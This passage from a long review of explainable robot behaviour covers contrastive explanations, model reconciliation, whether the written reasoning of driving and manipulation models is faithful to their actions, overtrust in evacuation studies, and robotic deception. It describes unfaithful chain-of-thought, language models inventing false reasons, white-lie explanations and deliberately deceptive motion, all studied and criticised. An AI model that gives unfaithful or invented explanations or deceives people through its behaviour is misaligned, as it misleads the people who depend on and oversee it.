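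These street studies were done before many people had encountered driverless taxis, and people who now see such cars every day may have learned to use their signals. The studies also concern approaching cars, whereas a stationary car gives a pedestrian no motion to read, as in the Waymo accident that killed the cat. A signal that always comes on a few seconds before the wheels turn could have warned the woman beside the car that it was about to leave. Showing her whether the car had detected her would be harder, because two people standing beside the car could not work out from a light that means "I have detected someone" which of them the car had detected.

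## Explanations in words, and whether they are true

A robot's movements and signals can show people what it is about to do, but seldom why. Explaining why usually takes words, and large language models now let almost any robot answer questions in fluent English. It is much harder to tell people the part of the reason they don't already know, and to make sure it is the real reason.

### What people want to know

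For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues showed 100 people videos and written reports of robots doing housework and collected 1,893 questions they would want to ask the robot. Although the instructions asked for questions that would make the robot explain itself, only about a tenth were why-questions. Questions about the details of what the robot had done were twice as common. People also asked what else it could do, how well the job had gone and how long it had taken.

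The participants rated how important it was that a robot could answer each of their questions. They gave the highest ratings, averaging 4.0 out of 5, to questions about possible trouble, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something and how it made sure it was doing the job correctly. Why-questions averaged 3.6, and only questions about the robot's mental states, such as whether it had enjoyed the task, scored lower. But the participants were imagining a robot of their own, and most of the robots they saw were succeeding. Only 29 of the questions were about what the robot would do next, probably because the participants were not in its way.

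Reasons matter more in *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), an earlier study that Wachowiak also led. Its 186 participants watched 16 videos of successful encounters, errors and tasks that the robot could not do, and indicated how they wanted the robot to respond. Explaining why was one of the two most popular responses in every type of situation except normal, successful behaviour. Apologising or asking for help suited far fewer situations.

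The two results are compatible if people mainly want reasons when something surprises them. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), a study of robots that help clean a kitchen, found that the more an action surprised people, the more they wanted an explanation. They preferred short explanations that gave the intention behind the confusing action and the relevant circumstances. The hospital robot therefore has little need to explain an ordinary delivery, but a patient who sees it stop at the bed and leave will probably want to know why.

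### Why this and not that?

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. One of the main findings was that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil. The patient's question "Why did the robot leave?" could have several foils:

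- Why did it leave instead of giving me my medicine? It could not match my wristband to the order.
- Why did it leave instead of trying again? It has a rule that two failed scans cancel a delivery.
- Why did it go to its dock instead of to the next bed? It had no other deliveries.

Each answer is true, but would disappoint a patient who had a different foil in mind. Knowing the foil also lets the robot give a shorter answer. It can leave out its motors, its map and the pharmacy's order, because these would have been the same if it had handed over the medicine. Miller found that people expect one or two causes instead of a complete list, and that statistics rarely satisfy them without a cause. For example, it would not help the patient much to hear that three per cent of the robot's visits end this way.

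Only 28% of the why-questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected stated a foil, the alternative the speaker had in mind, so a robot usually has to guess it. If someone asks why it put an orange in a lunchbox, it could check which other fruit was on the table.

Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, distinguish reporting a plan from explaining a choice. A robot with a plan can state what it is doing and for what purpose, much as SHRDLU did. To explain why it did one thing instead of another, it also has to go back over the plan and work out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

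Merhout and Inclezan (2026) do this in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* with a program that schedules hospital nurses. The program gets penalty points for breaking rules: three for ignoring a nurse's preference, and five plus the number of missing nurses for an understaffed shift. A night shift with one nurse instead of three therefore adds seven points. To explain a decision, the program finds the penalties that a different decision would have incurred. A nurse who asks why a colleague has no night shifts might learn that nights would have gone against the colleague's stated preference.

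With the same method, the robot could tell the patient why two failed scans are enough to cancel a delivery. If the designers had written down a penalty for giving medicine to the wrong person, the robot could report that another attempt would have raised the risk of that mistake. Swartout found this kind of justification missing from expert systems.

### The smallest set of facts

A foil often comes from a false or incomplete picture of the situation. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) turned this observation into a method of calculating explanations. The robot has a model of its task, which includes the current state of the world, the goal, and what each action requires, what it achieves, and the time or other resources it uses. The listener has a model too, and if the two differ, the robot's best plan can look like a poor one. The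 robot can then choose a plan that the listener would expect, or correct the listener's model. Correcting it is called model reconciliation.

Let C(π, M) be the cost of a plan π in a model M, and C\*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's plan is the best one in its own model, but it puzzles the listener if

C(π, listener's model) > C\*(listener's model)

An explanation is a set of changes to the listener's model, all of which must agree with the robot's model. It is complete if the two costs are equal after the listener accepts the changes. The aim is to find the smallest complete set.

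Suppose a nurse is waiting for a robot to bring medicine from the pharmacy. The nurse expects it to use the lift, which takes 3 minutes, but it uses the ramp, which takes 5.

| Route | Nurse's model | After "the lift is closed" | Robot's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 3 minutes | closed | closed |
| Ramp | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Courtyard | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 4 minutes, but the door is locked |

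At first, the ramp scores 5 in the nurse's model and the best route scores 3, where lower is better. Once the nurse learns that the lift is closed, the best route also scores 5, so the robot's choice makes sense. The software finds this explanation by trying changes to the nurse's model and checking whether the ramp has become the best route. The robot's model may also include a wet floor near the X-ray department and a battery that is 60% full. These facts are true, but the explanation leaves them out because the nurse doesn't need them to understand the route.

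The shortest explanation can fail when the listener learns more. If a colleague later tells the nurse that the courtyard takes only 4 minutes, the ramp will look like a mistake again, because the nurse doesn't know the courtyard door is locked. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no remaining difference between the models could invalidate it. Here, a monotonic explanation must say both that the lift is closed and that the courtyard door is locked. A busy nurse may prefer the shorter explanation, but someone investigating a late delivery would want the longer one.

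One example from the work on model reconciliation is a wheeled robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives. A person who doesn't know this will think that tucking in the arm wastes time and, if steering, may skip the step and tip the robot over. Telling the person that the robot must tuck in its arm before moving is enough to explain the plan. Later work, listed in the book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), extended model reconciliation to plans whose outcomes are uncertain.

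### When the robot is wrong about its listener

Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the robot already had the listener's model, in the same format as its own. In practice, the robot has only an estimate of that model. According to *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024), designers can base the estimate on past interactions, but in the worst case it is empty.

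If the estimate is wrong, the robot may explain the wrong thing. For example, if the nurse had already seen the notice on the lift and expected the robot to cross the courtyard, "The lift is closed" would be useless, but the software would still record the matter as explained. If the estimate wrongly showed that the nurse knew about the lift and thought the courtyard was slow, the software would find nothing to explain and the robot would stay silent. If the estimate were empty, the robot might recite facts about the building that the nurse has known for years.

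One remedy is to give an explanation that suits several possible listeners. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes earlier work on "conformant" explanations, which hold for a set of possible models. With only one more fact than an explanation for a single route, "The lift is closed and the courtyard door is locked" would satisfy a nurse who expected either route.

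*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* describes a method that lets people add a constraint by asking a contrastive question. If the nurse asks "Why not the courtyard?", the planner tries to solve the problem again with a route through the courtyard, and the robot can report what goes wrong. This is more reliable than guessing what the nurse expected, because the question makes it clear. The method requires a robot that can take follow-up questions and a person with time to ask them.

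A robot that meets a visitor for the first time has no past interactions with them to learn from. Thellman and Ziemke's experiments suggest that it can reasonably start by assuming the visitor expects it to perceive what a human would. If the robot stops for a glass door, the visitor probably doesn't know that it can't detect glass reliably.

Even with a correct estimate, the robot may have several smallest explanations to choose from. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some of these more than others, although they are equivalent in theory. The calculation also assumes that listeners can work out the best plan as well as the robot can. Designers therefore still need to ask nurses which explanations they find useful.

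### False reasons that work

Model reconciliation succeeds when the robot's plan looks like the best one, and a false explanation can also make it look that way. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) describes a rescuer who takes a long detour through a building after an earthquake. To justify the detour truthfully, the rescuer would have to mention every pile of rubble on the other routes. Falsely saying that one door is blocked would explain it at once. The software could generate white lies like this if its designers dropped the rule that every change must agree with the robot's own model.

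In the hospital, "the whole north side is closed" might satisfy the nurse faster than the truth about the lift and the courtyard. But the nurse might then send a patient the long way round to the X-ray department. People use what they learn from an explanation for other purposes, so an explanation is not justified just because it ended the conversation.

An explanation that matches the robot's model can also be false. Suppose the lift reopened at noon but the robot's map still marks it as closed. "The lift is closed" is then a faithful explanation of why the robot took the ramp, but it is false. The faithful explanation makes this kind of error easy to fix, because a nurse who has just used the lift can have someone correct the map, whereas an invented reason would have hidden the error.

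*When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (Khalastchi, 2026) draws lessons from a three-year project on social robots and recommends storing each claim with its source, its time and whether anyone has verified it. A robot could then say "The lift was out of order at nine this morning", which remains true after the lift is repaired.

The project also had trouble with timing. When a man declined to play a game with an office robot called Alice, the robot turned its shoulder to him, paused, and then said "No worries, it's all good." A language model was composing the reply, which took longer than the turn. Each part worked as programmed, but the order made the robot seem to be sulking. A hospital robot that apologises for blocking a bed after it has already driven off could give a similar impression.

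### Robots that write before they move

Planning software can explain its decisions by citing the facts and costs that its model contains explicitly. Vision-language-action models contain no such explicit facts or costs, but some now generate text before they generate movement. The text may describe the scene, list the steps the robot has completed and state the next one. Engineers call this embodied chain-of-thought, after language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. A learned model produces both the text and the movement, and the text may have little influence on what the robot does, even though it resembles SHRDLU's readable goals.

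In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance. A robot might drive better when it writes out its reasoning, even if that reasoning gives the wrong explanation for why it turned left.

Text and movement can also disagree. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a version of π0 to write plans for household tasks in a simulator. In one example, the model was told to put soup and butter in a basket. It correctly wrote that it had to pick up the soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese. On tasks like those in its training, the written plans were always correct, and most failures came from movements that did not carry them out.

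Wu and colleagues added a check that runs while the robot works. For each written step, the model proposes ten possible sequences of movements, and a simulator predicts how each would end. A separate vision-language model compares the predicted results with the written step, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes. With this check, the robot succeeded in 94 to 97% of familiar tasks. On tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways, the check improved performance by up to 15% over earlier methods. When the background and camera angle changed, the success rate was 45%, over 17% better than the next best method. The vision-language model sometimes misjudges the predicted results. A physical robot would also need some other way to predict the results of its movements, such as a digital copy of the ward.

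Wu and colleagues call a robot's text faithful when it matches what the robot then does. This matters to bystanders, who mostly need to know what the robot will do next. An arm that displays "pick up the cup" and reaches for the patient's glasses is worse than one that displays nothing. Checking movements against the text also gives the text some influence over what the robot does, because a different written step would allow different movements. But the check doesn't show why the model chose that step.

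### Testing a car's reasons

Foutter and colleagues examined reasons more directly in Alpamayo, a family of driving models that write out their reasoning before they output a path. They compared a version trained on annotated examples with one trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. For each of 200 driving scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each text fitted the scene. The researchers also recorded which version's path was closer to an expert driver's.

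Better text was only weakly connected with better paths, though the two should have improved together if the text guided the car. Steering improved most reliably in scenes where reinforcement learning had also improved the text, but it often improved where the text had stayed the same or become worse. The sample is too small to show how much influence the text has, and Foutter and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The result is still a good reason not to treat better driving as evidence that a model's explanations have become more truthful.

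They then defined five consistency checks. The text describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre and names a decision, such as giving way or keeping in lane. The checks compare:

1. the scene with the description
2. the description with the justification
3. the justification with the decision
4. the decision with the path
5. the justification with the path

A text passes only if it is consistent at all five points. The researchers trained a smaller model, which they named Pinocchio, to carry out these checks. It learned from judgements by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the check. They then trained a driving model with rewards for accurate paths and for texts that Pinocchio judged consistent. The training scenes came from the United States, and about 20,000 test scenes came from Germany:

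| What the training rewarded | Texts that passed all five checks | Average error in the path |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond imitation of examples | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Accurate paths | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Reasoning that matched an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Accurate paths and Pinocchio's approval | 61.4% | 4.32 |

The gains of 4% and 18% that Foutter and colleagues report are therefore percentage-point differences from the two strongest comparisons, training for expert-like reasoning and training for accurate paths. Training for consistency made the paths slightly less accurate, with an error about 4% higher than with training for accurate paths alone. Nearly four in ten texts still failed at least one check. Gemini supplied the judgements that Pinocchio learned from and also scored the test, so the model may partly have learned what Gemini accepts.

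A harder test used image software to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 of the German scenes. A model that acts on its stated reasons should change both its text and its path. For the model trained with Pinocchio, the path responded appropriately in 21 scenes and the text in 12, but the two responded together in only 5. For Alpamayo, they did so in about 3, so the reported 1.6-fold improvement is a difference of roughly two scenes. A model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down for the cyclist and then sped up. None of the models had trained on artificial images, which may have made the test unusually difficult.

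### Why consistency is not proof

Foutter and colleagues prove that consistency is necessary for faithfulness. If a model acts through its text, each step depends on the one before, from the scene to the description and eventually to the path. A perfect checker would then find all five pairs consistent, so a failed check counts against the explanation. Passing every check does not prove that the explanation is faithful, because a network could compute the movement and a matching text separately.

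To tell these cases apart, someone has to interfere with the text. If an engineer replaces "keep in lane" with "turn right", a car that acts through its text should turn right, whatever its camera shows. For the last step of the text, this condition can be written as:

P(movement | do(text = t), scene) = P(movement | t)

The term "do" means that the engineer sets the text to t instead of letting the model write it. Foutter and colleagues consider such interventions generally impractical to train on, so they trained for consistency instead.

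The robot arm at the bedside shows what the checks can miss. Suppose three arms all write "There is a hand near the cup, so I will stop" when a hand in a white sleeve comes close, and all three stop. They would all pass the five checks in that scene. They differ in what controls the movement:

| What controls the movement | Bare hand near the cup | White cloth and no hand | Hand in a white sleeve, text replaced with "the way is clear" |
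|---|---|---|---|
| The text, which correctly reports hands | Stops | Carries on | Carries on |
| The sight of a hand, independently of the text | Stops | Carries on | Stops |
| The sight of a white sleeve | Carries on | Stops | Stops |

The arm that responds to white sleeves gives a false reason, and a patient who relies on it could get hurt. The arm that responds directly to hands is harder to judge. Its explanation is unfaithful by Foutter and colleagues' strict definition, because the text has no effect on the arm's movement. But a patient who hears that it stopped for a hand learns what it responds to, and will correctly expect it to stop for a hand again. People often act before putting their reasons into words, as when someone catches a falling cup and then says that it was falling. This arm is also safer in one respect, since a mistaken sentence cannot make it hit anyone.

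For the people around a robot, the movement has to depend on the factor that the explanation names, but the words themselves do not have to help produce the movement. If separate processes produce the text and the movement, a software update could make the two stop matching, so engineers would have to repeat the tests. Engineers can also test only for the factors they think of. For example, they would need to suspect that the robot was responding to a person's sleeve before they thought to try a bare arm.

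### An explainer for each part of the robot

Many robots still consist of separate modules, such as planning, navigation and speech, which leave records of what they did. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) attaches a separate explainer to each module of a home-assistance robot and adds a selector that decides which explainer should answer a question. If a module has failed, the selector picks that module's explainer. Otherwise, a language model picks the one that best fits the question.

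The explainers work in different ways. The navigation explainer gives the navigation logs to a language model. The explainer for asking people for help uses a causal model to calculate what would have had to be different for the attempt to succeed, which gives a contrastive answer. The speech explainer has a fixed sentence for its one known fault. Another explainer ranks the ingredients that most influenced the robot's pizza recommendation.

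Love and colleagues tested the system in 20 situations that called for an explanation, most of which they had caused themselves, for instance by blocking the robot's path or giving it a faulty plan. They therefore knew the true cause each time. With three versions of each task and three ways of asking, they obtained 180 answers. They compared these with answers from a single language model that received all the logs, and from a version that combined the output of all the explainers:

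| System | Named the true cause | Included something false | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR, with one selected explainer | 97% | 7% | 1.7 seconds |
| All explainers combined | 92% | 32% | 10.1 seconds |
| One language model with all the logs | 73% | 28% | 7.9 seconds |

More information led to more false statements. When the robot could not fetch a coffee because it was plugged into its charger, HEXAR gave that reason. The combined version gave the same reason but falsely added that the robot had planned the errand wrongly. Miller's finding that people expect one or two selected causes would also favour the shorter answer.

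The three markers belonged to the research team, although they did not know which system had produced each answer and almost always agreed. The test covered one robot with five modules, and no ordinary users took part. At a false-statement rate of 7%, a ward robot that gave 40 explanations a day would include something false in about three of them, and patients could not tell which.

HEXAR's method works best when a robot's modules correspond to the reasons people ask about. For example, "the robot is charging" is a recorded state that disables navigation. A single learned network records no such states, so an explainer attached to it would still have to determine what the network responds to.

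Khalastchi notes that the reasoning a model reports may not be faithful, and regards the commands it issued, their times and the resulting changes of state as stronger evidence of what happened. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without the relevant logs might make up an answer. It could tell the patient that the robot left because of a low battery, merely because robots often leave for that reason.

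### When there is no true reason to give

An explanation that misstates why a robot acted does not meet the requirement of comprehensible behaviour, even if it is fluent and satisfies the listener. Someone who wrongly believes that a robot arm stops for hands may put a bare hand in its way, so a false explanation undermines the safety that comprehensible behaviour is meant to provide. It also fails to tell an injured patient what happened, and it leaves a patient whose medicine did not arrive contesting the decision on grounds that had nothing to do with it.

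People can find even an empty explanation persuasive, so if a robot's plausible guess reassures hospital patients more than silence would, that is not evidence that they have understood anything. The survey *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) mentions beliefs that people hold about robots, such as that robots do not lie and that their knowledge is correct, and notes that these beliefs change with experience. A hospital that lets its robots invent reasons is relying on this trust, and could lose it when a patient needs to believe a real warning.

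If written reasoning helps a robot perform better, designers can keep it inside the controller and show people only the parts they have tested. If a check like Wu and colleagues' compares the robot's movements with the written step, the robot can reasonably announce that step as its next action. It should state a reason only if a record supports it, or if engineers have changed the supposed cause and confirmed that the behaviour changes too.

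In other cases, the robot should say that it has no explanation. In one of the 180 tests, HEXAR selected the wrong explainer and replied that it did not have enough information to answer. The reply was unhelpful but not misleading. At the bedside, the robot could say "I stopped, but I can't tell you why. The nurse can report it." That helps only if the nurse can pass the question to someone who will investigate.

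Merhout and Inclezan base their explanations on the philosopher Paul Grice's four rules of conversation: be truthful, give the right amount of information, be relevant and be clear. These rules also limit how a robot may keep a reason private. It can leave a patient's HIV medication out of its explanation and refer the patient to the nurse, but it should not blame its battery, because the patient would then have no reason to ask the nurse.

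## How understandable behaviour can mislead

When a robot points at a door, people understand that they should go through it, but they may be wrong about whether the robot has any information about what is on the other side. Clear signals, friendly faces and satisfying explanations can make people feel that they understand a robot when they don't.

### Following a robot out of a fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, simulated a fire to find out whether people would trust a robot guide. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each of 26 participants to a conference room, and it guided half of them badly. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, it went into the wrong room and drove round in a circle twice before it reached the right one. While the participants completed a survey behind a closed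 door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, lit up in red, pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building rather than the doorway they had come in through, which had exit signs.

All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it go wrong a few minutes earlier. They easily understood its arm signals but may have misjudged its limits. Most said afterwards that they thought the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would have programmed it to mislead people.

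Following the robot was not obviously foolish, because the back exit was real. Smaller trials with the other 16 volunteers are more worrying. In some, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down, but participants still followed it in the emergency. In others, it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Most people in those trials did not leave the way they had come in, and some went towards the dark room even though furniture blocked it.

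It is less clear why they did this. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports several explanations from the researchers. Participants may have guessed they were in no danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment. Someone who follows a robot to be polite has not misunderstood it, so the experiment shows more about people's behaviour than their beliefs.

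### Did the result hold up?

A result of 13 out of 13 is also less decisive than it sounds. If only 80% of people would follow a robot that had just made mistakes, all 13 people in a group would still follow it about once in 18 tries.

In the team's earlier virtual studies, people had not followed a faulty robot. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that a feeling of real danger may increase trust, perhaps because frightened people are glad to hand over responsibility. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes a later virtual experiment in which a robot offered to lead people all the way to an exit. The proportion who followed depended heavily on the circumstances:

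| | Robot had made no mistake | Robot had made mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| No crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Crowd running the other way | 45% | under 12% |

When the robot only pointed the way to another robot, between 2% and 27% of people followed its directions. The robot in the smoke did something closer to this, yet all 26 people followed it. Wagner, who also worked on the original experiment, cites another team's physical robot, which only about 12% of evacuees followed, and says that physical tests of his laboratory's simulation results have been mixed. The unanimous result is therefore a poor guide to how most people will treat most robots. But in the virtual version without a crowd, most people still followed a robot that had just led them astray.

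People also defer to robots outside emergencies. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 135 people saw a rapid series of aerial images with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their answer.

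Participants' first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58.3% of cases, even though it had told them in advance that it could be wrong, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. Those who gave in were no surer of their new answer than of their old one, with average confidence of about 48 out of 100, compared with 49 before. People who thought the robot was more intelligent gave in more often, so a mistaken view of its abilities probably played a part. A general warning that a robot can be wrong evidently does little to correct such a view.

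### Reasons with nothing in them

In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask people at a library photocopier to let them go first. When the asker had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if they were given no reason, and 94% agreed if the asker was "in a rush". But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone who wants to use a photocopier. The empty reason had no effect when the asker had 20 pages to copy, so people seem to examine a reason more carefully when agreeing is more inconvenient.

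In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) used a mock diet app to test whether empty explanations affect trust. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used the app to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad, and it recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and the third saw empty ones, for example that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Four people in each of the two groups that saw explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

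Eight of the ten people who saw empty explanations said they felt they understood how the app reached its results. Only six of those who saw real explanations said so, and two of those who saw none. The groups were too small for firm conclusions, and all participants had a background in IT. Still, the result is another reason not to measure comprehensibility by asking people whether they understood.

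The evidence from robots is weaker. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, put people in a virtual office where a robot first led them in a figure of eight round some cubicles. An emergency then began, and a crowd ran one way while the robot pointed the other. The proportion who followed the robot depended on its message:

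- 12% with no message, in an earlier experiment
- 22% with "would you like to follow me?"
- 25% with the added reason "because I am a robot"
- 32% with "because I am an emergency robot"
- 44% with "because I know the closest exit"

The empty reason was hardly more persuasive than the bare request, and its effect was not statistically different from that of no message. The last message is more troubling because it was the most persuasive, yet people had nothing to gain by following the robot, since the two exits were equally far away.

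People do not accept just any explanation. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy if its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI system's guesses about which Eurovision songs had won. Fewer people followed the system than when it gave no explanation.

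Fluent language makes a poor reason harder to spot. In *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability*, Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026) warn that robots built on large pretrained models tend to give persuasive but generic explanations that do not acknowledge the models' limits. In one of their examples, a robot backs away from a neurodivergent person and says, "I am giving you space because you seemed uncomfortable". The explanation sounds considerate and may accurately report what the robot inferred, but the person may have been comfortable.

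One remedy is to give the case against an answer as well as the case for it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed 125 high-school graduates a language model's answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for them. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the right ones and about 53% of the wrong ones. When an explanation argued for the answer, people accepted 75% of the right answers and about 58% of the wrong ones. When the explanation argued both sides, people accepted 68% of the right answers and about 47% of the wrong ones.

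Palod and colleagues call the one-sided explanations persuasive but not informative. That is a little harsh, because people who saw them accepted more right answers than wrong ones and judged slightly better overall than people who saw no explanation. But only the two-sided explanations reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by more than a point or two. A hospital robot could similarly give both sides by saying, "This looks like your medicine, but I could only read part of your wristband."

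### Smiles and hesitation

Suppose the hospital robot has a face on a screen. It smiles when its camera registers something face-shaped, but that camera is not connected to the steering. Before it hands over a cup of pills, it tilts its head and pauses to wait for the hospital's network. A patient may take the smile to mean that the robot has noticed them and will steer round their feet, and the pause to mean that it is checking the dose. A patient who believes this sees less reason to move their feet or read the label.

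Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that a robot can deceive people without anyone intending it, because what matters is the false belief and the harm it leads to. A robot's appearance and behaviour can make people overestimate what it can do. Holbrook and colleagues cite an extreme case in which people placed more trust in a robot that made a mistake and reacted with humanlike expressions than in a neutral version that made no mistake.

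Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, distinguishes three kinds of robotic deception by what the false impression is about:

- **External state deception** misrepresents the world outside the robot. An example is telling a patient that the lift is closed when it is open.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests that the robot has an ability or inner state that it lacks, such as pain or concern.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals an ability or inner state that the robot does have. An example is the robot that closes its eyes but keeps recording.

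Danaher considers hidden state deception the worst kind and calls it betrayal, because the robot uses a person's trust to serve a purpose the person cannot see. He thinks superficial state deception is usually not a worrying form of deception. His view, which he calls ethical behaviourism, is that people should judge a robot by how it behaves, not by whether feelings lie behind its behaviour.

The sociologist Sherry Turkle objects to robots that cry, laugh or express concern, because "simulated feeling is never feeling". Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger worry that companies can watch and manipulate people by exploiting their automatic reactions to humanlike features. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel reply that people respond to emotional cues without first forming a belief about the robot's inner life. They consider a cue honest if it helps the person and the robot coordinate their actions.

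Damiano and Dumouchel's standard fits the ethics of comprehensible behaviour quite well. If designers made the robot hesitate only when it had trouble matching the wristband to the order, the pause would be a useful warning to check the label, even though the robot would not feel doubt. But designers cannot control what people predict from a cue. A patient who sees the robot look concerned may correctly expect it to slow down, but wrongly expect it to fetch a nurse if they faint. The cue is acceptable only if the predictions people are likely to act on are mostly correct, including those the designers did not have in mind.

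Public opinion partly supports Danaher. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) had 498 people each read one of three stories. In one, a robot carer lies to a woman with Alzheimer's disease to spare her distress. In another, a housekeeping robot secretly films a visitor, and in the third, a shop robot pretends to be in pain. Participants judged the secret filming the most deceptive and approved of it least, and they often blamed someone other than the robot, such as its designers. They found the lie and the pretended pain about equally deceptive, but generally approved only of the lie. However, each kind of deception had only one story, so participants may have approved of kindness to a sick woman and not of external state deception in general.

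### Movement that hides a goal

Misunderstandings about smiles are often accidental, but engineers can also plan a movement to mislead. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, reversed the method for legible movement, so that the planner looks for the path that minimises

∫ P(true goal | movement so far) dt

The integral adds up the probability of the true goal over the whole movement. In the earlier example of the two cups, a hand that went through (2, 2) made an observer 80% sure that the right-hand cup was the goal. If the hand is heading for that cup but first swings left through (−2, 2), the observer gives that cup a probability of only 20%. This deceptive path is 17% longer than the straight one, while the legible path is 4% longer.

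Dragan's *Legible Robot Motion Planning* describes a study in which six people and a professional animator designed deceptive paths for a simple robot. By far the most common strategy among the six people was to exaggerate the motion towards the wrong goal. A motion planner could reproduce this strategy, as well as paths that switched between the goals or stayed ambiguous. In a test of the three strategies, 313 people each watched a video of a disc that stopped at one of six points on its way, named the goal they thought it was heading for, and rated their confidence. Exaggeration fooled people most. It makes an observer "confidently wrong", in Dragan's words, rather than unsure, as ambiguity does.

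People often fail to notice that a robot has deceived them. In a game against a real robot arm, 12 people had to guess which of two bottles the robot would grab and take it before the robot did. After a deceptive reach, seven thought the robot had meant to trick them, but five thought it had not. Three of those five explained the movement by the mechanics of the arm, for instance that it had to stretch that way first. Trust in the robot fell overall, though people rated it a better opponent. Similarly, a pedestrian who jumps out of a robot's way may mistake a deliberate feint for clumsiness and not realise there is anything to complain about.

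Deceptive movement has legitimate uses in games and sports, where players expect it, and perhaps in physiotherapy, to get patients to exert more force. In a corridor, it would mislead people by exploiting their ability to read movement. If a robot carrying opioids has to keep its destination private, it can show each turn just before making it instead of feinting. Engineers can also use the mathematics of deceptive movement to find ordinary movements that accidentally suggest the wrong goal.

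### Who is operating the robot?

A person can predict a robot's movements correctly and still be wrong about who is controlling it. For example, a hidden researcher controlled the guide robot in the smoke-filled hallway and deliberately made it take wrong turns. Participants who thought the robot knew the building were relying on that researcher.

The same uncertainty applies to robots in private homes. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for household chores. For chores that NEO could not yet do by itself, 1X offered sessions in which an employee would guide it remotely. Joanna Stern, who tried NEO for The Wall Street Journal before the launch, reported that a person remotely operated it for every task she saw it do. 1X said that its staff would connect only with the owner's approval, and that owners could blur people in the video and put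 parts of the home off limits.

These safeguards are valuable, but they mainly protect the owner, whose informed consent does not cover other people in the home. A visiting friend, a cleaner or a child may see the same soft-bodied machine folding towels in both cases, unable to tell whether a stranger is watching them through its cameras. If nobody tells them, this comes very close to the secret filming that participants in the study by Rosero and colleagues condemned.

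Remote operation also misleads people about what the robot can do. Someone who watches it carefully put away wine glasses will probably assume that it can handle glass on its own, when in fact the employee was controlling it. They may then leave it alone with a glass near a toddler. The opposite mistake is just as serious. A patient who wrongly believes that a nurse is watching through the robot's camera may call out to it for help.

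A manufacturer could correct much of this with a light or label that is visible from every side whenever a person is watching or steering. The remote connection itself should trigger the signal, so that no operator can switch it off. People would still need to learn what the signal meant, which is a reason to use plain words such as "A person is controlling this robot". Software can also balance the body while an employee moves the hands, and the label would then have to make clear at least that someone can see and hear.

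### Testing for correct understanding

Designers can find out whether people understand a robot correctly by extending the test with the interrupted videos:

1. Record the robot in ordinary encounters and in some where it fails.
2. Stop each recording shortly before the robot does something that matters to the people around it.
3. Ask viewers what it will do next, and include "something else" among the answers.
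4. Ask how likely they think it is that their answer is right, from 0 to 100%.
5. Compare the average confidence with the percentage of correct answers.

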